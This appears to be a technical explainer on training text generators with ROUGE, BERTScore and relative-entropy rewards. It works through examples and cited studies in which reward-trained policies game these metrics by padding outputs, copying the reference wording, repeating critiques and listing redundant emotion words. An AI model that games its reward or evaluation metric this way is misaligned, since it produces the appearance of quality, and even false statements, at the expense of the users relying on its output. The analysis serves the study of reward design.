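# ROUGE, BERTScore and relative entropy as training rewards, and the risk of learned copying

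## How text generators are trained on a reward, and what the three quantities measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it generates text by drawing one token after another. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing by adjusting it so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and works on whole outputs. The model produces a complete text, a program gives that text a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward texts more probable. Researchers call a language model being trained this way a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt.

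For summaries and other free text, the reward has often come from ROUGE and BERTScore, two scores that researchers designed to grade finished systems against human writing. ROUGE counts the words that an output shares with a reference answer. BERTScore compares the two texts using vectors that represent how each word is used in its sentence. Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, measures how far the policy (the model being trained) has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and training subtracts it from the reward as a penalty. The policy can raise its reward by summarising better, but it may also be able to do so by copying, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. How easily copying raises the reward depends on what each quantity measures and how it is calculated.

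### Source text, reference text and reference model

Suppose a policy is given a long newspaper article about a court ruling and asked for a one-sentence summary. The article is the source text, the material in the prompt that the policy works from. An editor has also written a summary, "The court rejected the appeal on Monday," which is the reference text. The scoring program compares every output with the reference text, but the prompt doesn't include it, so the policy has no access to it. The reference model, despite the similar name, is a frozen language model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The relative entropy penalty measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference model.

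Published work sometimes confuses the source text, the reference text and the reference model's output. *Response-act Guided Reinforced Dialogue Generation for Mental Health Counseling* (Srivastava, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) presents a counselling dialogue system built on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It describes computing ROUGE, BERTScore and relative entropy "between the proposed and the reference language model's outputs". Read literally, this compares the system's output with GPT-2's text instead of the human reply. The paper also warns that under a standard reward a model "may start copying text from reference text to maximize ROUGE". The concern is reasonable, but a model can't directly copy a reference text that isn't in its prompt, though over many updates it can learn phrases that recur across reference texts. It can directly copy the source text, which raises ROUGE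 wherever the source and the reference use the same words.

### The training loop

In each round the algorithm takes a prompt, samples one or more complete outputs from the policy and passes each of them to the scoring program. It subtracts a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected for that prompt. Then it changes the policy's parameters a little, so that outputs above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less so, and samples again from the changed policy. The direction of the change is the policy gradient:

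$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(y)-r_0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, $r(y)$ the reward, $r_0$ the baseline and $J$ the expected reward.

The formula avoids a difficulty that Lemberger (2020) explains for students in *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Summarization*. Neural networks learn by differentiation, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the score. The ROUGE score of a fixed sentence doesn't depend on the parameters, so its derivative is zero. But the expected score over everything the policy might write changes smoothly with the parameters, because the probability of each output does. That expectation is the sum of $\pi(y)\,r(y)$ over all outputs, so its gradient is the sum of $r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi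 = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is also the expected value of $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ under the policy, and we can estimate it from the policy's own samples without differentiating the metric.

The baseline does not change the estimate's average (probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero), but it makes the estimate much less noisy. Lemberger describes using as the baseline the ROUGE score of the output that the policy produces when it picks the most probable word at every step. Training then reinforces sampled outputs that score higher than that output.

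Imitation training scores each word separately, given the human-written words before it, and never grades a complete output of the model. It also treats any departure from the reference text as an error, although a document has many acceptable summaries. Researchers wanted to train on ROUGE because it scores the finished text and was already the measure papers used to compare summarisers. ROUGE is also fast to compute, which is partly why *RL4F* (2023) uses the plain average of three ROUGE scores as the reward for a model that writes feedback to help another model repair its outputs. The reward is given only once an output has ended. The software library in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) already had ready-made interfaces for using both ROUGE and BERTScore as rewards.

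Both the counselling system and *RL4F* used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that normally trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the baseline. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and which needs no value model. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and lets the group supply the standard of comparison. Output $i$ receives the advantage

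$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the output's tokens, a negative one pushes it down. The algorithm also caps each step: once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective.

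GRPO was first used for tasks where an answer is right or wrong, but *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) explains that it can work with any numerical reward, which makes it suitable for free text. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) applies it to multi-document summarization, with a weighted sum of a topic score and a length score as the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when a group's rewards are nearly alike, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With ROUGE as the reward, a trivial difference in wording between two outputs can then cause as large an update as a real difference in content would.

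The loop raises whatever number the scoring program returns. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework, without learning the material. They attribute the problem to how designers specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and add that a very good algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. If that is right, better training methods will not fix a badly designed score, so it matters a good deal what ROUGE counts.

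### ROUGE

Lin's *ROUGE* introduced the ROUGE family of scores in 2004 to replace human graders. Even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the summarisation contests of the time would have taken more than 3,000 hours of work. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and Lin's basic score was a recall, the share of n-grams (runs of $n$ words) in the reference text that also occur in the output.

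Recall alone favours long outputs, since a summary that goes on long enough will contain most of the words in any reference text. Current practice therefore combines it with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. If $m$ is the number of matches,

$$P=\frac{m}{\text{n-grams in output}},\qquad R=\frac{m}{\text{n-grams in reference text}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

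F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it simplifies to $2m$ divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts, where $m$ is the number of matching n-grams. ROUGE-1 applies this to single words and ROUGE-2 to pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE clips the matches, so a word that occurs three times in the output and twice in the reference counts as two matches. Without clipping, a policy could raise its precision by repeating one word that is likely to appear in the reference.

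ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin gives the example of the reference text "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2 because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L improves on this by scoring the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, though 0.5 is still half the maximum score for a sentence that reverses who kills whom.

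Now take the editor's sentence about the court and two possible outputs.

- Reference text: "The court rejected the appeal on Monday."
- Output A, a fair paraphrase: "Judges turned down the challenge at the start of the week."
- Output B, which is false: "The court accepted the appeal on Monday."

The reference text has seven words and six adjacent pairs. The counts below ignore capitalization and punctuation, include common words such as "the", and use no stemming (reducing words to their stems).

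| | Output A (fair) | Output B (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the output | 11 | 7 |
| Matching words, clipped | 2 (the, the) | 6 (the, court, the, appeal, on, Monday) |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 2/11 = 0.18 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 2/7 = 0.29 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| **ROUGE-1 F1** | **0.22** | **0.86** |
| Matching pairs | 0 of 10 | 4 of 6 (the court, the appeal, appeal on, on Monday) |
| **ROUGE-2 F1** | **0** | **0.67** |
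| Longest common subsequence | 2 (the … the) | 6 (the court … the appeal on Monday) |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | **0.22** | **0.86** |

Output A contains "the" three times, but the reference text contains it only twice, so clipping limits the count to two. These are Output A's only matches. Output B matches six words out of seven, but the unmatched word is the one that states the ruling.

If A and B form a GRPO group of two with ROUGE-1 as the reward, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.32. A therefore receives an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1, and the next update makes the false sentence, B, more probable. In a group of two, the advantages are always −1 and +1 unless the scores tie, so rewards of 0.85 and 0.86 would have produced the same advantages. Real groups are larger, and a third output that used "rejected" in the editor's wording would score higher than B, but B would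 still score higher than A.

A second reference text would raise A's ROUGE score if it used A's vocabulary, because Lin's rule for several reference texts takes the best match among them. However, most training data supply only one reference text.

ROUGE scores can depend heavily on the settings used. Removing common words before counting, an option in many ROUGE programs, would change A's score from 0.22 to zero and B's to 0.75, while stemming would change neither. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and found that only 5% list their settings. On one standard news dataset, switching stemming on raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points out of 100, while the top five models differed from each other by 0.50 on average, so inconsistent settings could change a published ranking. In training, the settings are part of the objective, and a reward that drops common words pushes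 the policy towards different outputs from one that keeps them.

Lin tested ROUGE on averages, whereas a training run applies it to one output at a time. He correlated each system's average score, over 29 to several hundred summaries, with average human ratings of how much of the content the summaries covered. Such averages can hide many pairs like A and B.

### BERTScore

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) aimed to improve how metrics score paraphrases. In their opening example, the reference text is "people like foreign cars". Two older overlap metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-1 does too, giving the first 0.44 and the paraphrase 0.25.

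BERTScore swaps exact matching for similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a token. In the networks used here, BERT and its relatives, the vector is contextual: the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each token in the reference text then goes with whichever token of the output is most similar to it, and the mean of these best similarities is the recall. Precision runs the other way, from each output token to its best partner in the reference text. With $x_i$ for the vectors of the reference text and $\hat{x}_j$ for those of the output, all scaled to length one,

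$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the reference text be the headline "Appeal rejected" and the output "Judges rejected challenge", and suppose (these similarities are invented) that the network yields:

| | Judges | rejected | challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
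| Appeal | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| rejected | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Recall averages the best value in each row: (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875. Precision averages the best value in each column: (0.50 + 0.95 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.75. F1 is 0.81. ROUGE-1 would be 0.40 because only one word matches exactly. It gives no credit for "challenge", which here gets most of the credit for a match.

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each one with the most similar token in the other text regardless of the other pairings. Two output tokens can therefore match the same reference token, and the formula has no equivalent of ROUGE's clipping. Zhang and colleagues also offer a weighted version in which rare words count for more. In either version, a high score means that the two texts contain tokens that are used in similar ways, which doesn't guarantee that the texts agree.

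Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them. They average the score over a million random pairs of sentences and map that average to 0, while a perfect score stays at 1. Rescaling doesn't change which of two outputs has the higher BERTScore, but it matters when a reward adds BERTScore to another score. If the average is 0.8, for instance, rescaling multiplies every difference between outputs by five, so a BERTScore term that had been a small correction to ROUGE could come to dominate it.

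### Relative entropy

ROUGE and BERTScore compare two texts. Relative entropy compares two probability distributions, here the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, on the same prompt:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that for the court article only outputs A and B were possible, that the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and that after some training the policy gives B 0.9 and A 0.1. With natural logarithms,

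$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368$$

The relative entropy would also be 0.368 if the policy had moved the same distance towards the true sentence, with probability 0.9 on A. Reversing the order of the two distributions, to measure from the reference model to the policy, gives 0.511. Training uses the order that gives 0.368, which weights each output by how often the policy now produces it.

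No computer can sum over every possible text, so training code estimates relative entropy from the outputs it has already sampled. For each output, it subtracts the reference model's log probability from the policy's. The average of these differences approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. A single sample can give a poor estimate, even a negative one, although relative entropy is never negative. In the example, a draw of A gives −1.61 and a draw of B gives 0.59.

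A low relative entropy means that the policy still behaves much as it did before, including any habit of copying it already had. The calculation uses neither the reference text nor any judgement of quality. Srivastava and colleagues, who use the same formula, write that a lower value "demonstrates better generations", but that follows only to the extent that the reference model writes well.

### The combined reward

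Researchers began mixing these quantities early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) weighted BERTScore and ROUGE equally in one of its training objectives. The counselling system of 2023 added a weighted relative entropy penalty, together with a further term for whether the reply was of the right conversational type (a question, say, or a greeting). Without that last term, which is specific to dialogue, and with $y^{*}$ for the reference text, the reward is

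$$r(y)=a\cdot\mathrm{ROUGE}(y,y^{*})+b\cdot\mathrm{BERTScore}(y,y^{*})-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The designer chooses the weights $a$, $b$ and $\beta$. Standard GRPO leaves the last term out of the reward and subtracts it in the training objective, next to the normalised advantages, so a given $\beta$ does not have quite the same effect as it would against raw scores. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives 0.04 as GRPO's default. If that value is applied to raw scores, with ROUGE-1 as the only metric and $a = 1$, raising the probability of the false sentence B from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the expected score by 0.25 and the penalty by 0.015. None of the three terms compares the output with the source article, which appears in the formula only as part of the prompt given to both models.

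## Where word overlap and text quality come apart

The argument for using ROUGE as a reward has three premises:

1. ROUGE tracks human judgement, so texts that people rate highly tend to score highly.
2. It tracks human judgement of single outputs, as well as averages over whole systems.
3. It continues to track human judgement after a training run has pushed the outputs towards a high ROUGE score.

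If all three premises are true, a policy that learns to score higher on ROUGE also learns to write better. Lin's evidence concerns only averages, but training scores individual outputs, so the case for using ROUGE as a reward also depends on the other two premises. Most of the experiments testing those two date from 2017 to 2021 and used models much weaker than current ones. Their findings about fluency may no longer hold, but ROUGE is still calculated the same way.

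### Averages over systems

ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, although they argue against using ROUGE as a reward. However, Lin's human ratings measured only coverage of content, and a summary can mention everything important while being false or hard to read.

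Even the averages can mislead when a system writes better than the people who wrote the reference texts, because making its output more like those texts is no longer an improvement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a project in which human labelers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer, and then trained policies to score well on it. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference texts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the reference texts. Yet the policies trained on human feedback scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the models trained by imitation.

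### Single outputs

Böhm and colleagues tested ROUGE on individual summaries, using human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard news dataset. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one reference summary. Five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1. The team called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article, then checked how well each metric picked out the good ones.

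| Score | Rank correlation with ratings | Linear correlation | Share of its picks that were good | Share of good summaries it picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.30 | 39% | 43% |
| Reward learned from human ratings | 0.51 | 0.53 | 56% | 61% |

A linear correlation of 0.30 means that ROUGE-1 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The last row is for a network that Böhm and colleagues trained on part of the ratings and tested on the rest. It uses the article and the summary but no reference text. Its higher figures show that the ratings were fairly predictable, so careless raters can't fully explain the poor results for ROUGE. The ROUGE rows are hard to interpret because a fifth of the summaries were the reference texts themselves, which match perfectly. Including them raises ROUGE's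 correlation with the ratings if raters liked them and lowers it if they didn't.

ROUGE can still rank systems well despite these low correlations. If an output's ROUGE score is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and score and quality correlate at 0.3, then the error's standard deviation is about 3.2 times that of quality. Under these assumptions, a system that writes better than another by one standard deviation of quality on every article would get the higher ROUGE score on a single article only 59% of the time. Over 100 articles, it would have the higher average about 99% of the time.

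In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers who compared two summaries from the same imitation-trained model preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, and for the larger of two such models, simply picking the longer summary also matched the labelers 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, agreement with ROUGE fell to about 50%. These pairs were harder to judge, since the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%. But the reward model still matched the labelers 62% of the time, so the summaries differed in quality in ways that ROUGE did not detect.

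Böhm and colleagues conclude that the poor performance on single summaries "severely misleads" reinforcement learning, but a low correlation alone doesn't establish that. A training run also averages over many thousands of outputs, so errors unrelated to the policy's behaviour mostly cancel out, although they slow learning. Errors do lasting damage when they depend on something the policy can control, such as its choice of words.

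The court ruling gives examples of such errors. The reference text is again "The court rejected the appeal on Monday," and the scores are calculated without stemming.

| Output | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Judges turned down the challenge at the start of the week." | Yes | 0.22 |
| "The minister opened the new bridge at noon." | Unrelated | 0.27 |
| "The court accepted the appeal on Monday." | No | 0.86 |
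| "The court had not rejected the appeal on Monday." | No | 0.88 |

The negated sentence ranks first because it contains all seven words of the reference text and adds only "had" and "not". The fair paraphrase ranks last, below a sentence about a bridge. Those two sentences each match only the word "the", twice, but the one about the bridge ranks higher because it is shorter.

Removing common words before counting overlap makes the negation problem worse. Many lists of common words include "not", and with such a list the negated sentence and the reference text both reduce to "court rejected appeal Monday", so the negated sentence gets a perfect score. Böhm and colleagues removed common words because doing so raised the correlation with human ratings, so a setting that improves ROUGE on average can evidently still give a contradiction a perfect score.

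ROUGE gives some credit for accuracy in this example. A policy gains 0.14 by replacing "accepted" with "rejected" in the editor's sentence. But a policy that already has the ruling right gains 0.78, more than five times as much, by replacing the paraphrase with the editor's wording. Training therefore pushes the policy much harder towards the expected wording than towards the right ruling. The push towards that wording is consistent across articles, so more training doesn't average it out.

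### One reference text or several

There is usually only one reference text, though a competent editor might have written many others, and the ranking of two outputs can depend on which one is used. If the reference had instead been "Judges turned down the challenge on Monday," the fair paraphrase would score 0.56 and the false "The court accepted the appeal on Monday" would score 0.43.

Sampling more outputs for the same prompt doesn't remove this noise. In GRPO, every output in a group is scored against the same reference text, and subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove the extra reward an output gets for using that editor's vocabulary. The noise cancels only over many prompts, or with more reference texts per prompt.

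How much several reference texts help depends on how one combines them:

| Reference texts used | Fair paraphrase | False "accepted" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First editor only | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Second editor only | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Both, taking the best match (Lin's rule) | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Both, taking the average | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Under Lin's rule, an extra reference text can raise a paraphrase's score but can never lower any output's, so it doesn't penalise a false sentence that already resembles one of the reference texts. Averaging does lower the false sentence's score, but it also penalises an output that matches one editor's wording perfectly and the other's poorly. In this example, the false sentence still scores higher under both rules. More reference texts reduce the dependence on one person's vocabulary, but each comparison still counts words and gives no special weight to the word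 that states the verdict.

The reference text may also be a poor summary. CNN/Daily Mail takes its reference texts from the "highlights" that news sites print with their articles, often for readers who have already seen the headline. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the highlights. Thirteen of the highlights left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. A policy rewarded for matching highlights like those ten gets credit for guessing facts that the article doesn't contain.

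### Padding

An output can also raise its score with unnecessary words. For example, an output that contains the whole seven-word reference text about the court, followed by 20 unrelated words, has a recall of 7/7, or 1, and a precision of 7/27, or 0.26. Under a reward based on recall alone, it ties with the reference text itself. F1 penalizes it heavily, lowering its score to 0.41, but that is still nearly twice the fair paraphrase's score.

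F1 discourages padding only up to a point, which a short calculation can locate. Let $m$ be the number of matches, $L$ the length of the output and $n$ the length of the reference text, so that F1 is $2m/(L+n)$. Suppose the policy adds one more word, which has a probability $p$ of being a new match. The addition raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{L+n+1}>\frac{2m}{L+n},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{m}{L+n}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

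An extra word therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, which is typical for news summaries, the chance must be better than one in five. The name of a person in the article will often meet that threshold, whether or not the summary needs it. With recall as the reward, any chance above zero is enough. The policy can learn to add such words without calculating these chances, because training reinforces outputs that score above the baseline, and those will more often contain such words.

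The same rule applies to ROUGE-2, with word pairs in place of words. ROUGE-2 scores are lower, so padding can raise them with fewer matches. At a ROUGE-2 of 0.16, adding words raises the score if more than 8% of them complete a matching pair. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) reports that, with ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. This low threshold may explain why. Böhm and colleagues cite research which found that, between 50 and 110 tokens, longer summaries get higher ROUGE F1 scores.

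### Selecting and training for a high score

Reward training depends most on the premise about optimised outputs, which researchers can test without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N summaries of the same post and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used ROUGE as the score, with N as high as 2,048, and asked people to compare the selected summaries with the reference texts. Human preference for the selected summaries peaked early as N grew, then fell. With learned reward models, preference peaked later and substantially higher.

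Best-of-N sampling changes no parameters, so unstable training can't have caused the decline. If ROUGE measured quality with ordinary random errors, stronger selection would bring shrinking gains but no losses. The decline suggests a problem specific to the highest-scoring outputs. Learned reward models have the same weakness in a milder form. When the researchers trained policies hard against an early version of their reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preference.

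Paulus and colleagues had run the corresponding training experiment three years earlier. They trained a summariser on about 287,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles in three ways. One version learned only by likelihood, the imitation training described earlier. Another started from that model and continued with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and a third mixed the two objectives. For 100 test articles, five evaluators rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article), without knowing which model had written it.

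| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest ratings on both questions. Readability fell by more than two and a half points out of ten. An earlier version of the paper by Paulus and colleagues gave different readability ratings but ranked the models in the same order: 7.88 for likelihood, 5.43 for ROUGE and 8.15 for the mixture.

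One of their examples shows what the evaluators objected to. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed a race because of a technical failure. The ROUGE-trained model's summary began with a good sentence, taken almost word for word from the article, but continued in fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ended in stray single words and full stops. This summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, against 41.58 for the likelihood model's and 44.00 for the mixed model's. Truncated sentences towards the end were the most common fault in the ROUGE-trained model's output, as one would expect if adding a fragment raises the expected score whenever it has a one-in-five chance of matching. Several of the fragments here do match, since the reference text also says that Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg.

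The mixed model beat the likelihood model on all three ROUGE scores and both human ratings, so a ROUGE reward did improve the summaries as long as another objective kept the sentences complete. The improvement was modest, about 0.3 points on each human rating. At the time of the experiment, models had to learn to write from a few hundred thousand summaries. A current model writes fluently before reinforcement learning starts, so it may be less likely to end summaries with sentence fragments. The BLEUBERI project of 2025 got good results from a related overlap score.

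ROUGE-trained summaries had problems besides fluency. Böhm and colleagues took an existing system that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them, and trained the selection step once with ROUGE as the reward and once with a reward learned from human ratings. The ROUGE version had a ROUGE-1 of 40.9 and an average human rating of 1.75 out of 3, while the other version had a ROUGE-1 of 39.2 and a rating of 2.20. Raters scored the ROUGE version higher on 15% of the documents and the other version higher on 75%. The sample was only 20 documents and three raters, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant. Broken grammar is unlikely to explain it, because both versions used the same rephrasing step. Six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the other's.

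The same team found that training on ROUGE can upset even the averages over systems. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles by three systems that only select sentences:

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 94.5 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 83.4 |
| NeuralTD | Learned from human ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 | 85.6 |

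The human ranking is the reverse of the ROUGE ranking. These systems differ in design as well as reward, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward less well than the one in which only the reward changed. Böhm and colleagues attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE score to its longer summaries, some of which were repetitive. Three systems are too few to overturn Lin's result, but they suggest that it holds for systems not optimised for ROUGE and can fail for those that are.

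Training on ROUGE can also fail to raise ROUGE scores. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a large pre-trained summarisation model, on nine datasets with a mixture of likelihood and a ROUGE-L reward. Most scores were slightly higher than with likelihood training alone. On CNN/Daily Mail, for example, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.58 to at most 40.88. The summaries for that dataset also contained more phrases that were not in the source text, so a ROUGE reward doesn't always lead to more copying. The paper has no human ratings, so it can't show whether readers would have noticed any improvement.

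To choose the mixture, Parnell and colleagues first tried different weights with a plain policy gradient. ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail's validation set was 35.6 with 90% of the weight on likelihood, but only 3.5 with 10%, which means the summaries shared almost no words with the reference texts. Several other datasets showed a similar collapse. This failure differs from the Jenson Button example because the policy didn't obtain the reward. Part of the cause may be that each update used a single article, so the noise of a single reference text went straight into the parameters. The collapse did not occur in short runs on 1,000 examples, and each figure comes from only one run. The collapse is evidence that ROUGE can be hard to learn from on its own, but not evidence about whether high-scoring summaries are good.

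### Similar exploits in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report policies that learned to pad their outputs, even though the rewards matched paraphrases better than ROUGE does. Both rewards compared an output with human-written answers by meaning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses to a prompt and choose the better response. A model can choose correctly by guessing, so they added a reward for critiques that resembled those of human annotators. A separate language model extracted the points from both critiques and measured how much they overlapped. Recall here is the share of the human annotator's points that the trained model also made.

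Before training, the team compared several versions of this measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. The most accurate version, recall over all the points, agreed with the hand labels 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the corresponding F1 version. But when the team used recall as the training reward, the policy learned to write too many critiques, which raised the reward while its benchmark results got worse. Recall was accurate on a fixed set of outputs but became unreliable once the policy began to adapt to it.

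The team used F1 instead, which worked at first. In longer runs, the policy began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became very long and its reward for critiques kept rising, while its choices between the two responses became less accurate. Wang and colleagues then instructed the language model that measured the overlap to check for repeated arguments first. ROUGE's clipping similarly guards against repetition, but it doesn't protect against a policy that adds many different words, each with some chance of matching.

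Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a policy in *AffectGPT-RL*. They trained a model to watch a video of a person and list, in its own words, the emotions on display. The reward compared the list with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions, so that a synonym of the right label would count as correct. Additional synonyms in the list did not affect the score, while each further word was another chance to match a label. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant.

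Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the list was longer than the human one. They tried three versions of different strictness. One divides the number of human labels by the number of words in the list, so a list twice as long as the human one gets half the reward. All three stopped the long lists, but the strictest also made the reward decline during training. The test score was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. Since the reward was the task's official test metric, the extra words may account for the whole difference.

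## What embedding similarity fixes and what it leaves open

The fair paraphrase of the court ruling, "Judges turned down the challenge at the start of the week," scored only 0.22 on ROUGE-1 against the editor's sentence, "The court rejected the appeal on Monday." Its BERTScore can be much higher, because the vectors for "Judges" and "court" should be fairly similar, as should those for "challenge" and "appeal". The vectors depend on context, so the one for "challenge" should be closer here to the word's legal sense than to the sense of a difficult task. Training on BERTScore therefore reduces the main problem with ROUGE, since the policy loses less reward when it departs from the editor's vocabulary.

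However, the false sentence, "The court accepted the appeal on Monday," also scores well. Six of its seven words occur in the reference in the same positions. Suppose those six match perfectly (a slight exaggeration, since changing one word shifts the vectors of its neighbours). Then even if "accepted" had zero similarity to everything in the reference, precision and recall would both be 6/7, or 0.86, the same as the ROUGE-1 score. Any similarity between "accepted" and "rejected" raises the score, and a similarity of 0.7 would bring it to 0.96. To rank first, the paraphrase would have to average more than that over all its tokens, including "at the start of". BERTScore can therefore raise the paraphrase's score considerably and still rank it below the false sentence.

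### Opposites, negations and numbers

"Accepted" and "rejected" probably have similar vectors, because BERT learned by predicting hidden words from the words around them, and either verb fits the gap in "The court ___ the appeal." *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a machine translation matched its reference except that one had "happiness" where the other had "anger". The BERTScore was 0.85. A different method, which turns each whole sentence into a single vector, gave a similarity of 0.61.

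*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports the same figure, 0.85, as the average BERTScore for translations with one critical error, meaning one that seriously distorts the sentiment. This figure is hard to interpret alone because unrelated sentences can also get high raw scores. It is more informative that translations with one non-critical error had an average score within three points of those with one critical error. The same was true of BLEU, the standard n-gram overlap score in machine translation, and of METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, so on this test embeddings had the same weakness as the older scores.

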